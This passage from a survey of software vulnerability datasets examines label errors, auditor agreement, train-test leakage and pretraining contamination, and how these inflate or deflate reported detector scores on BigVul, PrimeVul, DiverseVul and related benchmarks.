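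The rest of the gap is a factual disagreement over which commits fixed vulnerabilities. Croft and colleagues judged that about 7% of the Devign functions they checked came from commits that fixed no vulnerability. Risse and colleagues put this share at 27%. Ding and colleagues judged that 58% of the functions they checked were unrelated to security, mostly because the commits were unrelated to it. Devign has no CVE records, so an auditor has to infer from the commit whether it fixed a security flaw. One commit message in the dataset mentions removing "ad-hoc leak checking code", which sounds like security work but is not.

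Croft and colleagues checked only "vulnerable" labels. Risse and colleagues offer another explanation for that study's higher figure, but they wrongly say it also covers functions labelled secure.

### How closely do auditors agree?

Raw agreement between two auditors is misleading, because they would sometimes agree even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

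*p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each said yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

Zhang and Chen compared their agent's decisions with the labels of Risse and colleagues on the 92 BigVul functions that both had judged. The agent confirmed 48 and rejected 44, while the human team confirmed 35 and rejected 57. They agreed on 71 functions, or 77.2%.

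By chance, both would accept a function in 48/92 × 35/92 of cases and both would reject it in 44/92 × 57/92, so they would agree 49.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.772 − 0.495) ÷ (1 − 0.495), or about 0.55.

| Comparison | Dataset | Functions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Risse's team | BigVul | 92 | 77.2% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Croft's team | BigVul | 63 | 68.2% | 0.36 |
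| Risse's team and Croft's team | BigVul | 70 | 77.1% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Risse's team | DiverseVul | 87 | 78.2% | 0.50 |

The comparison between the two human teams is the most informative, because the sample of Risse and colleagues included all 70 functions that Croft and colleagues checked in BigVul. Sampling luck cannot explain their differences. Croft and colleagues accepted 38 of the 70, and the published agreement rates imply that Risse and colleagues accepted 26. The teams disagreed on 16 functions, so Croft and colleagues alone must have accepted 14 of them. A split this uneven is more consistent with one team using a looser definition than with careless errors, which would fall more evenly on both sides.

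The labels are also hard to judge even under a single definition. The two auditors on Croft and colleagues' team reached a kappa of 0.627 before they discussed their differences, and the two on Risse and colleagues' team reached 0.64. These values cover several datasets, so they are only roughly comparable with the 0.55 between the teams. Still, an automated audit that agreed much more closely with either team would match that team better than its own members matched each other.

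The agent's disagreements with Risse and colleagues on BigVul also went mostly in one direction. In 17 of the 21, the agent confirmed a function that the human team had called secure. For seven of these, the team had traced the CVE's flaw to a different function, and for the other ten it had concluded that the commit was not a security fix. Both findings can be compatible with VulValidate's "confirmed", which requires only that the function has some real defect. The agent's 40.5% confirmation rate for BigVul labels therefore probably overestimates how many functions contain the flaw that the CVE describes.

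The agent's rejections were more reliable on BigVul, where Risse and colleagues agreed with 40 of 44. On DiverseVul, they agreed with only 19 of 28 (calculated from the published rates), although Zhang and Chen had agreed with 98% of the DiverseVul rejections they sampled in their own review. With only 28 functions, the exact share is uncertain, but the disagreement is a reason to treat a rejected label as strong evidence, rather than proof, that the function is safe.

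### Secure labels have had far less scrutiny

The table of label accuracy covers only functions labelled vulnerable. Croft and colleagues left out the others because no method can reliably show that code has no flaws. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021), a review of earlier research, suggests that "unlabelled" would be a more accurate term for functions without a reported flaw.

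The available evidence comes from latent vulnerabilities, which are flaws that were in the code before anyone reported them. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) examined Firefox source files and found more than three times as many latent vulnerabilities as reported ones. A dataset built from the reports available at the time would have labelled the affected files non-vulnerable. The study also concludes that most of the label noise is in the non-vulnerable class and is not randomly distributed across files.

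*Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) traced latent vulnerable functions for BigVul and Devign. About 90% of them did not appear in the datasets, and 5.1% were labeled non-vulnerable. The datasets partly avoid mislabeling because they include only some of each project's code. If a dataset included every function, about 89,000 latent vulnerable functions would be mislabeled.

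The 5.1% is a share of the latent functions the study found, so it does not measure what share of "secure" labels is wrong. Even a low error rate would matter, because there are so many of these labels. The copy of BigVul that Croft and colleagues used has about 178,000 functions labelled non-vulnerable. If 1% of them contained a flaw, the labels would miss almost 1,800 vulnerable functions, compared with the 4,412 labels that VulValidate confirmed in the whole dataset.

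VulValidate does little to close this gap. Zhang and Chen's corrected release combines the three datasets and labels 521,701 functions non-vulnerable. The agent tested fewer than 7,000 of these, which had been labeled vulnerable until it rejected that label. Nearly all the others keep their original label, and nobody has tried to exploit them.

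## How much of the test data has the model already seen?

A test score is supposed to predict how a model will perform on new code. If the test functions, or close copies of them, were also in the training data, the model can score well by remembering them, even if every label is correct. This is called leakage, and in vulnerability data it takes four forms:

- Exact copies: the same function is in both the training set and the test set, perhaps with different spacing.
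- Near-duplicates: the training set contains a slightly different version of a test function, often its own repaired version.
- Time travel: the training set contains fixes that developers made after the flaws in the test set came to light.
- Pretraining contamination: the test code was in the huge body of text on which developers first trained the language model.

Nong and colleagues found that 49 of the 90 datasets for which data leakage matters never address it. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found data leakage in more than a fifth of them.

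### Exact copies

To find exact copies, a program removes spaces, tabs and line breaks and compares the remaining text, usually by using a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Ding and colleagues compared the vulnerable functions in four test sets with all the training functions. The share with a copy in the training data was 18.9% for CVEfixes, 12.7% for BigVul, 3.3% for DiverseVul and 0.6% for Devign. Their own dataset, PrimeVul, had no such copies.

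The copies have several causes. DiverseVul had already removed duplicates, but it hashed the raw text, so copies with different spacing survived. Devign includes the same function from two commits that fixed the same CVE.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) report in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that 54% of the before-and-after pairs in CVEfixes repeat another pair. This is compatible with the 18.9%, because the 54% counts repeats anywhere in the dataset, while the 18.9% counts only vulnerable test functions with a copy in training. They also removed 94% of BigVul's pairs because the before and after versions were identical. That figure is not a leakage rate. The removed pairs are evidently functions that the fix left unchanged, since the 10,632 remaining pairs roughly match the 10,900 functions that BigVul labels vulnerable.

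A model tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on may still have seen some of the test data. Li and colleagues found 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities in DiverseVul, one of the datasets PrimeVul draws on, so a model trained on DiverseVul would already have seen much of a PrimeVul test.

### The VulRepair case

VulRepair, a 2022 model that repairs flaws instead of detecting them, shows how much exact copies can inflate a score. Its input is a vulnerable function with a CWE category in front and markers around the faulty lines, and its output is the corrected code. The VulRepair paper reported a score of 44%, counting a repair as correct only if it exactly matched the developers' fix.

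BigVul and CVEfixes draw on the same CVE records, so merging them can create duplicates. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair*, found that about 60% of the pairs were duplicates in a dataset that combined the two and was split at random into training and test data.

Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, became suspicious when some of the model's repairs contained information that was available only in the repaired code. They found 1,593 duplicates within the training set and 91 within the test set. Of the 1,615 distinct test examples that remained, 796 (49%) were also in the training set. Some functions appeared under two CWE categories, which hid further copies. When they ignored the category, the overlap rose to 923 of 1,595 (58%).

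They then retrained VulRepair and three similar models on cleaned data. Each score below is an average of six training runs:

| Data | Training examples | Test examples | VulRepair | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.4% | 33.2% | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| Shared examples removed from training | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Shared examples removed from test | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
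| As row 2, ignoring CWE categories | 3,995 | 1,595 | 7.1% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| As row 3, ignoring CWE categories | 4,918 | 672 | 10.3% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

A simple formula shows how leakage produces such a fall. If a share *s* of the test set was also in training, the reported score is

(1 − *s*) × *u* + *s* × *m*

where *u* is the score on unseen functions and *m* is the score on those the model has seen. With *s* = 49%, *u* = 13.2% and a reported score of 40.4%, *m* must be about 68%. VulRepair thus reproduced roughly two-thirds of the fixes it had already seen and about one in eight of the others. (This is approximate, because *u* comes from a retrained model.)

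Removing duplicates also leaves less training data, which could account for some of the drop. It cannot account for most of it, because the training set in the third row still contains every distinct example from the original one, and VulRepair scores only 13.2%. Zhou and colleagues independently reproduced VulRepair's published result to within 0.2 percentage points. When they then removed the duplicates and retrained the model, its score fell from 44.2% to 10.2%.

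Missing code is a separate problem. Yadav and Wilson examined 68 of the deduplicated test functions by hand. Of these, 38 contained all the code needed to understand the flaw and its repair, 30 had the right CWE category, and 21 passed both checks. That was too few for a meaningful score, so the drops in the table do not include the effect of these errors. VulRepair also reads at most 512 tokens of a function, and about 45% of the functions are longer. Zhou and colleagues describe a function whose faulty lines come after more than 800 tokens, so the model never received them.

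The cleaned scores may still be too high. Haonan Li (2025), in a signed peer review of Yadav and Wilson's paper, objected that exact text matching misses code that does the same thing but is written differently. But exact-match scoring also rejects correct repairs that differ from the developers' version, so the scores may understate how many flaws the models can fix.

Leakage exaggerated what the models could do, but better training can raise their low scores. When Yadav and Wilson first trained the models on a large, deduplicated collection of ordinary bug fixes, VulRepair reached 18.7% and the other three reached about 25%.

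Some of VulRepair's developers repeated the mistake in a follow-up project. Yadav and Wilson found that 511 of the project's 1,090 test functions were also in the bug-fix data used for the first stage of training.

### Near-duplicates

Hashing cannot find two functions that differ by one line. For that, researchers measure how much of their text overlaps, usually with the Jaccard similarity. This is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of items in either:

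J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The following function, adapted from an illustration by Nong and colleagues, copies `count` bytes into a 32-byte buffer without checking that they fit:

```
int load_name(const char *packet, size_t id) {
  char name[32];
  size_t count = get_count(packet);
  memcpy(name, packet + 2, count);
  return save(name, id);
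}
```

The fix adds one line before the copy: `if (count > sizeof(name)) return -1;`

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, compares only names and literal values such as numbers. The old version contains 11 different ones: `load_name`, `packet`, `size_t`, `id`, `name`, `32`, `count`, `get_count`, `memcpy`, `2` and `save`. The repaired version contains the same 11 plus `1`, so the similarity is 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92. If repeated items count each time they occur, it is 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86. Allamanis treats two pieces of code as duplicates if the first value is above 0.8 and the second is above 0.7, so this pair qualifies. (His tool skips code with fewer than 20 such items, so in practice it would need a lower limit for functions this short.)

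Ouchebara and Dupont use a different rule for VulSpot. They compare every run of five consecutive tokens and treat two functions as near-duplicates if they share at least 80% of these runs. If punctuation marks count as tokens, the two versions of `load_name` share 39 of 58 runs, or 67%, so they are not near-duplicates under this rule. Longer functions are more likely to meet the threshold, because one new line changes a smaller share of their runs.

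Since these rules can disagree about the same pair, duplicate rates from different papers are hard to compare. The next set of rates depends on another choice as well. Croft and colleagues used Allamanis's tool but counted two functions as duplicates only if they had the same label, which excludes a vulnerable function and its own repaired version. They then trained a detector with and without the duplicates shared between training and test data. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses:

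| Dataset | Functions with a duplicate | MCC with shared duplicates | MCC without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 17.0% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 10.1% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| D2A | 97.9% | 0.774 | 0.141 |
| Juliet | 83.7% | 0.909 | 0.814 |

D2A is the extreme case, with an average of 57 duplicates per distinct function, because it includes a function again each time the static analyser flagged a different line in it. Two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, also share much of their code because Libav began as a copy of FFmpeg. In BigVul, however, removing duplicates made almost no difference to scores. A high duplicate rate is therefore a reason to check a score, but it does not show how inflated the score is.

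Ouchebara and Dupont counted near-duplicates regardless of label, which gives a much higher rate. They first split VulSpot's C/C++ data randomly by row, assigning each function to the training or test set independently. With this split, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in training, and for 50% it was their own repaired version. A typical fix in VulSpot changes only two statements, so a function and its repaired version are usually near-duplicates. When they kept all functions from a commit in the same set, the rate fell to 16%.

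If the training data contains the repaired version of the vulnerable code, a repair model has already seen the answer. The effect on a detector is less clear, because a detector that had memorised the repaired version with its "secure" label would probably call the vulnerable version secure too, and lose points. The 57% therefore measures how often training and test data overlap, but not how much the overlap raises a detector's score.

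### Copies with opposite labels

If two identical functions have opposite labels, a model that sees only their text must give both the same answer, so at least one answer will be marked wrong. Zhang and Chen found 2,707 functions that appear with both labels across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, which is 10.5% of the functions labelled vulnerable. For 2,210 of them, the opposite label was in a different dataset. Conflicts inside a single dataset are less common. Li and colleagues removed 973 conflicting pairs from seven datasets, about 1% of the pairs left after their earlier cleaning.

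Croft and colleagues traced how these conflicts arise. In BigVul, a function can enter the dataset as secure because a fix left it unchanged, then enter again as vulnerable after someone reports a flaw in it. A project in Devign may apply the same fix to two parallel versions of its code. If the dataset's makers recognise only one of the two commits as a security fix, the same function gets both labels.

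Conflicting copies affect fewer than 1% of the functions in BigVul and Devign, but 25% in Juliet and 47% in D2A. The detector that Croft and colleagues trained on D2A found no vulnerable functions until they removed the conflicts, after which its MCC was 0.748. But D2A also contains many duplicates, and the table above shows that a similar score fell to 0.141 when duplicates were removed. A score can therefore still be misleading after only one of these problems is fixed.

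### Training on later fixes

Time travel, where a model trains on code newer than its test code, is easy to detect if each function has a date. In a random split, almost every flaw in the test set is older than some of the fixes in the training set, an advantage that a detector never has in real use. Ding and colleagues also found that random splits divide functions from the same commit between the training and test sets. In one QEMU commit, developers repaired the same flaw in several functions in the same way. A model that trains on some of these repairs is then tested on a very similar pattern.

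How much this raises scores is unclear. Croft and colleagues sorted each dataset by date, trained a detector on the oldest 40% and tested it on five later periods. Its performance did not decline significantly as the gap between training and test data grew. That suggests detectors do not go out of date quickly, although a modest decline could easily go undetected with only five periods. The experiment does not measure how much a detector gains from training on later fixes, because its training data included none.

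### Test code in the pretraining data

The three forms of leakage described so far occur when researchers divide a dataset, but pretraining contamination happens earlier. Developers train large language models on vast amounts of public code, which probably includes many of the projects in these datasets. Most developers do not publish a list of their training data, so outsiders cannot simply search it for the test functions.

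Researchers often compare dates instead. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in Java code, divides its test set separately for each model, counting a flaw as risky if its CVE was published before the model's pretraining data ends and as clean if it was published later. The whole test set is clean for older models, whose data ends between 2019 and 2022, but up to 59% of it is risky for the most capable models in the comparison.

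The four strongest of those models scored higher on the clean part, whereas memorising the risky flaws should have made them better at those. *JavaVulBench* suggests that the older flaws may be harder. If so, that could also hide some benefit from memorisation. The comparison used only 200 functions, so it is weak evidence either way.

Dates are also an imperfect guide to what a model has seen, because a vulnerable function is often public for years before anyone reports the flaw. The pretraining data may therefore include a test function that appears unseen based on its date, although probably not the report that identified it as vulnerable.

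When Evertz and colleagues deliberately added 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data, F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. Test data seen in pretraining probably raises F1 less, because the model usually sees that code without the labels that fine-tuning includes.

*SAGE* (2026), which describes a detector built on a language model, notes that BigVul and PrimeVul were probably in the model's pretraining data. To counter memorisation, it filters the fine-tuning data by similarity to the test set, with a threshold of 0.75. This prevents leakage during fine-tuning but cannot undo the exposure in pretraining, so the model may still remember the test functions.

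### Splits that prevent leakage

The best protection is to decide carefully which functions go into the test set. Each common method leaves a gap:

| How the data is split | What it prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by function | Nothing beyond the same row appearing twice | Copies, repaired versions and later fixes |
| At random, by commit | A function and its repair ending up on opposite sides | Copies from other commits, and later fixes |
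| By project | Training on the project in the test | Code copied between projects, and later fixes |
| By time | Training on later fixes | Near-duplicates of older code |
| By clone group | Training on a near-duplicate of a test function | Copies too different for the similarity rule, and later fixes |

A clone group is a set of functions that a similarity rule links together. Keeping each group on one side of the train-test split prevents the near-duplicates that the rule recognises from appearing in both sets, but the `load_name` example shows that which near-duplicates are caught depends on the rule.

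Splitting the data by project reduces duplication between the training and test sets but doesn't eliminate it, because developers copy code from one project to another. In a large collection of Java files, Allamanis found that 24.1% of test files had a duplicate in the training set under a random split, and 8.9% did under a split by project.

For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues sorted the commits by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation (choosing settings during training) and the newest 10% for testing. They also kept functions from the same commit in the same set and removed exact copies, but Ouchebara and Dupont point out that near-duplicates can still appear in both the training and test sets.

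VulSpot's main split also follows time, but uses the date on which each CVE became public. Ouchebara and Dupont leave a function out of a later part of the data if its clone group already appears in an earlier part, so no test function has a near-duplicate in training under their similarity rule. The three parts still contain 15,517 of the 15,932 vulnerable C/C++ functions. A second split reserves a random 10% of projects for testing.

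Splitting by time also weights VulSpot's C/C++ test set toward the Linux kernel, which supplies most of the dataset's recent C/C++ vulnerabilities. Only 337 of the 1,548 vulnerable functions in that test set come from other software, so a good score is mainly evidence of how well a model does on kernel code.

However an existing dataset is split, a model may already have seen the test code in pretraining. The usual remedy is to test on flaws reported after the model's training data ends, and VulSpot adds new CVEs every month for this purpose. Such a test becomes less useful once developers train newer models on data that includes those flaws.

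## What do wrong labels do to vulnerability detectors?

Wrong labels in a training set can teach a detector to flag the wrong code, and wrong labels in a test set make the detector's score higher or lower than it should be. A published score usually reflects both effects, because most researchers take their training and test data from the same dataset.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 functions labelled vulnerable and 430 of those labels are wrong, about the share that VulValidate rejected in BigVul. A detector flags 800 of the 1,000, at the same 80% rate whether the label is right or wrong. It also flags 80 functions labelled secure.

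| | According to the labels | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms, out of 880 | 800 | 456 |
| Precision | 91% | 52% |
| Recall | 800 of 1,000, or 80% | 456 of 570, or 80% |
| F1 | 85% | 63% |

Recall stays the same because the detector treats both groups alike. True precision is the measured precision multiplied by the label accuracy, here 91% × 57%. (This assumes that the 80 other functions really are secure. If some have unreported flaws, true precision is a little higher.)

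On the same test set, a perfect detector would flag only the 570 functions that really are vulnerable. Measured against the labels, it would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 57% and an F1 of 73%, so it would rank below a detector that is wrong about nearly half of its alarms.

Zhang and Chen measured the effect on five existing detectors. CodeT5 and LineVul read a function as text. DeepDFA, ReVeal and Devign (which shares its name with the dataset) work on a graph of the function that shows, for example, how values pass from one instruction to another. Each detector was trained once on the original labels and once on VulValidate's corrected labels. In the corrected data, functions with a rejected "vulnerable" label count as secure, and functions on which the audit reached no decision are missing. A further "common" test set also leaves out the functions with rejected labels. The table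 gives F1 in percent:

| Dataset | Detector | Original training, original test | Original training, corrected test | Corrected training, corrected test | Original training, common test | Corrected training, common test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 88.4 | 61.0 | 70.5 | 81.7 | 78.2 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 85.5 | 59.4 | 66.5 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| BigVul | DeepDFA | 67.8 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 71.4 |
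| BigVul | Devign | 27.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| BigVul | ReVeal | 33.4 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 22.3 | 24.3 | 22.5 |
| DiverseVul | LineVul | 31.5 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| DiverseVul | DeepDFA | 19.3 | 13.1 | 22.2 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DiverseVul | Devign | 24.7 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| DiverseVul | ReVeal | 23.6 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

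When only the test data changes, F1 falls for all five detectors on both datasets. LineVul's result on BigVul closely matches the invented example. Its precision drops from 90.7% to 46.7%, while its recall barely changes (80.9% and 81.6%).

The published scores show that most of LineVul's false alarms on the corrected BigVul test set were on functions whose labels the audit had rejected. For every 100 confirmed vulnerable functions, LineVul found 82 and raised 93 false alarms, 67 of them on functions with rejected labels. It had evidently learned to flag the kind of function that BigVul mislabels. DeepDFA raised only 20 such false alarms per 100 confirmed functions, and it rose from third place to first when the test labels changed. The comparison is not exact, because Zhang and Chen chose a new alarm threshold for DeepDFA and could test the model only on functions for which they had a graph.

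AUROC, another common measure, would not have revealed the problem. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen vulnerable function higher than a randomly chosen secure one. LineVul's AUROC on BigVul fell only from 96.5% to 96.0%, probably because the relabelled functions are a small minority among the many thousands of secure ones.

Most of the fall in F1 on DiverseVul has a different cause. The scores are almost as low on the common test set, which contains no relabelled functions. The audit left so many of DiverseVul's "vulnerable" labels undecided that the corrected test set has far fewer vulnerable functions but a similar number of secure ones. CodeT5's false alarms per vulnerable function rose from 1.3 to 2.2, about as much as they would if the number of false alarms had stayed the same and only the number of vulnerable functions had fallen. If many of the undecided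 functions are vulnerable, this part of the fall is a side effect of leaving them out.

### Wrong labels in the training set

Testing whether wrong labels also damage the detector requires changing the training labels while keeping the test set fixed. Training on corrected labels improved F1 on the corrected test sets for four of the five detectors on each dataset. The largest gains were 9.5 percentage points for CodeT5 on BigVul and 9.0 for DeepDFA on DiverseVul.

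On BigVul, however, most of the benefit disappears on the common test set. CodeT5, LineVul and Devign now score lower after training on corrected labels, as ReVeal already did, and only DeepDFA still gains. The earlier improvement in the first three came entirely from the functions with rejected labels, which they had learned not to flag as vulnerable.

For every 100 confirmed vulnerable functions in the corrected test set, CodeT5 found 83 and raised 89 false alarms when trained on the original labels. When trained on the corrected labels, it found 70 and raised 29 false alarms. Most users would probably accept missing 13 more vulnerable functions to avoid two-thirds of the false alarms, but the detector did not get better at finding flaws. It may flag fewer functions simply because the correction removed more than half of the vulnerable examples from its training data.

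The gain on relabelled functions is also open to doubt, because the same audit corrected both the training and the test labels. If the audit tends to reject labels on a certain type of function, rightly or wrongly, a detector can learn that tendency and score higher as a result. The results on DiverseVul are stronger evidence of a real benefit, since four of the five detectors keep their gains on the common test set. But each of Zhang and Chen's results comes from a single training run, and nobody has measured how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. Some of the differences are tiny (0.7 points for Devign on BigVul's common test set).

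*CleanVul* reports a similar experiment, with each result averaged over three runs. Its makers trained GraphCodeBERT, a small language model for code, on their filtered data and on the same collection before filtering, in which only 28.7% of the sampled labels were correct. The test sets contain equal numbers of vulnerable and secure functions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%:

| Training data | Tested on CleanVul | Tested on PrimeVul | Tested on SVEN | Tested on uncleaned data |
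|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanVul | 69.0% | 54.7% | 62.1% | 56.6% |
| Uncleaned data | 59.9% | 52.4% | 52.2% | 55.2% |

The PrimeVul and SVEN columns are the most informative, because other teams labelled those functions using other methods. The model trained on uncleaned data was barely better than guessing on either. Cleaning the training data added almost 10 points on SVEN but only about 2 on PrimeVul. The model trained on clean data was even slightly better on the uncleaned test set, although the other model might be expected to benefit there from having learned the same errors.

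An earlier study, *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection (Experience Paper)* (2023), found that label errors lowered the F1 of mainstream detectors by 20.7% on average in the worst case. Two methods for removing the errors improved performance by 10.4% on average. The five detectors in Zhang and Chen's experiment lost an average of 23% of their F1 on BigVul when only the test data was corrected.

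### Adding errors on purpose

To separate the effect of label noise from other differences between datasets, researchers can add errors to clean data. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this with 75,000 short Java programs. The model's task was to identify which of 250 programming problems each program solves. The study corrupted the training labels in two ways and tested on clean labels. Random noise replaced a label with any other, while "flip" noise replaced it with the next one on the list, so all the mislabeled programs for one problem got the same wrong label.

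| Model | No noise | 50% random noise | 40% flip noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (small, trained from scratch) | 93.0% | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| CodeBERT (pretrained on code) | 98.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT (pretrained on code) | 98.3% | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| UniXcoder (pretrained on code) | 98.4% | 96.7% | 90.2% |

Random noise hardly affected the pretrained models, even when half of the labels were wrong. Flip noise lowered their scores by 8 to 12 points, although it affected fewer labels. This supports the earlier argument that systematic errors do more damage than random ones. The training curves suggest why pretraining helps. The LSTM's accuracy on held-out programs peaked after about 15 passes through the data, then declined as the model memorised wrong labels. CodeBERT reached its best accuracy within a few passes and stayed there for many more.

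Pretrained models' tolerance of 50% random noise on a task with 250 possible answers does not show that vulnerability detectors can tolerate as much. With 250 answers, the random errors are spread so thinly that the right label is still by far the most common one for each kind of program. A detector has only two possible answers, so if half of its labels were wrong at random, they would contain no information.

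The noise rates are also hard to compare with those of mined datasets. VulValidate rejected 43% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels, but these are only about 2.5% of all the dataset's labels, because most of its functions are labelled secure. Even a low overall error rate can therefore distort much of what a detector learns about vulnerable code.

### From 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul

The best-known result about data quality in this field concerns StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues trained it on BigVul and measured an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's test set but only 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Four other models fell just as far. The right-hand columns show how many vulnerable functions each model missed when Ding and colleagues limited false alarms to 0.5% of the secure functions:

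| Model | F1, trained and tested on BigVul | F1, trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | F1, trained and tested on PrimeVul | Missed, trained and tested on BigVul | Missed, trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9% | 5.8% | 19.7% | 77.3% | 89.9% |
| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% | 81.8% | 88.8% |
| UniXcoder | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% | 62.3% | 89.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% | 69.1% | 89.6% |
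| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% | 61.7% | 91.5% |

The whole fall in F1 can't be attributed to bad labels, because several things changed at once. The 3.09% F1 score comes from a model trained on one dataset and tested on another. Training StarCoder2 on PrimeVul raised its F1 to 18.05%, so about 15 of the 65 lost points depend on the choice of training data.

Duplicates probably explain little. Even if StarCoder2 had recognised every vulnerable test function that has an exact copy in BigVul's training data, its F1 on the remaining functions would still be about 65%.

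Class balance matters more. Vulnerable functions make up about 5.8% of BigVul but only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set, and when flaws are rarer, the same false-alarm rate produces lower precision. If BigVul's test set has the same balance as the whole dataset, StarCoder2's published scores imply that it flagged about 71% of the functions labelled vulnerable and 2.2% of the others. At PrimeVul's balance, those rates would give an F1 of about 56%. *Does data sampling improve deep learning-based vulnerability detection?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which F1 dropped by an average of 73% on realistically imbalanced data, although changing datasets can introduce other differences.

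The same estimate can also account for wrong labels. If 43% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong and StarCoder2 flags those functions as readily as the truly vulnerable ones, its F1 at PrimeVul's class balance would be about 45%. This figure is rough, and the share of the drop attributed to each cause depends on the order of the adjustments. But the estimate is still 27 points above the 18% that StarCoder2 achieved after training on PrimeVul.

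The columns of missed flaws confirm that the fall in F1 is not due only to the mix of classes in the test set, because the share of flaws a model misses does not depend on that mix. StarCoder2 missed 69% of the flaws on BigVul and 90% on PrimeVul. But for CodeBERT the difference was only 7 points, so its much larger fall in F1 overstates how much harder PrimeVul was for it at that strict limit.

PrimeVul's test set is harder in at least one respect, because it contains only the newest 10% of commits, whereas BigVul's was split at random. Chen and colleagues also found that detectors do much worse on unfamiliar projects. StarCoder2's results fit this explanation. After training on BigVul, it classified both the vulnerable and the repaired version as secure in 97.7% of PrimeVul's pairs. It flagged almost nothing, whereas wrong "vulnerable" labels should make a detector flag too much. Perhaps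 it had learned signs of vulnerability specific to BigVul, such as the vocabulary of certain projects, which were missing from PrimeVul. Label noise may have contributed by tying the "vulnerable" label to those projects.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the imbalance had hurt training. They weighted errors on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily as other errors. This raised UniXcoder's F1 slightly, in one setting from 21.4% to 24.5%, but the model still missed about 90% of flaws at the strict limit on false alarms.

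### Accurate labels are not enough

SVEN has some of the most accurate labels of any dataset, yet models trained on it do not transfer well to other datasets. In *CleanVul*'s experiments, GraphCodeBERT reached an accuracy of 81.9% when trained and tested on SVEN, but only 52.5% on PrimeVul and 54.7% on CleanVul, both close to guessing. SVEN is small and covers only a few types of weakness. Even when almost every label is right, a model can apparently learn patterns that work on SVEN but are of little use elsewhere.

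Li and colleagues therefore built separate datasets for training and testing. TitanVul, the training set, contains 38,548 vulnerable functions from seven earlier datasets, which several language-model agents filtered. A manual check found 94% of its pairs valid. BenchVul, the test set, covers the most dangerous types of weakness with real and artificial examples, and reviewers checked that each function could be judged without the rest of the program. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, where guessing gives 50%:

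| Training data | Test set from the same dataset | BenchVul, real examples | BenchVul, artificial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 70.3% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| TitanVul | 59.0% | 88.1% | 78.5% |

The model trained on BigVul scored better on its own test set but did no better than guessing on BenchVul. A good score within one dataset is evidently a poor guide to performance outside it. It is less clear how much of this is due to wrong labels, because BigVul contains only C and C++ code and mostly memory errors, while BenchVul also tests web flaws such as SQL injection. Even with perfect labels, a model trained on BigVul would have had few chances to learn about those flaws.

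TitanVul also has an advantage because it comes from the same seven datasets as BenchVul's real examples. Li and colleagues removed overlapping functions, but similar code from the same projects may remain. Based on the published margin, the second-best training dataset also reached about 84% on the real examples. Adding artificial examples of rare weaknesses to TitanVul raised accuracy on real examples from 88.1% to 93.2%, which suggests that coverage matters as well as label accuracy.

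The model trained on TitanVul did much better on BenchVul than on TitanVul's own test set, probably because BenchVul excludes functions that nobody can judge without seeing other code, and TitanVul does not.

### Frontier models on cleaner labels

The detectors described so far are small by current standards. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, without further training. Each model judged a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately, and a pair counted as correct only if the model flagged the first and cleared the second.

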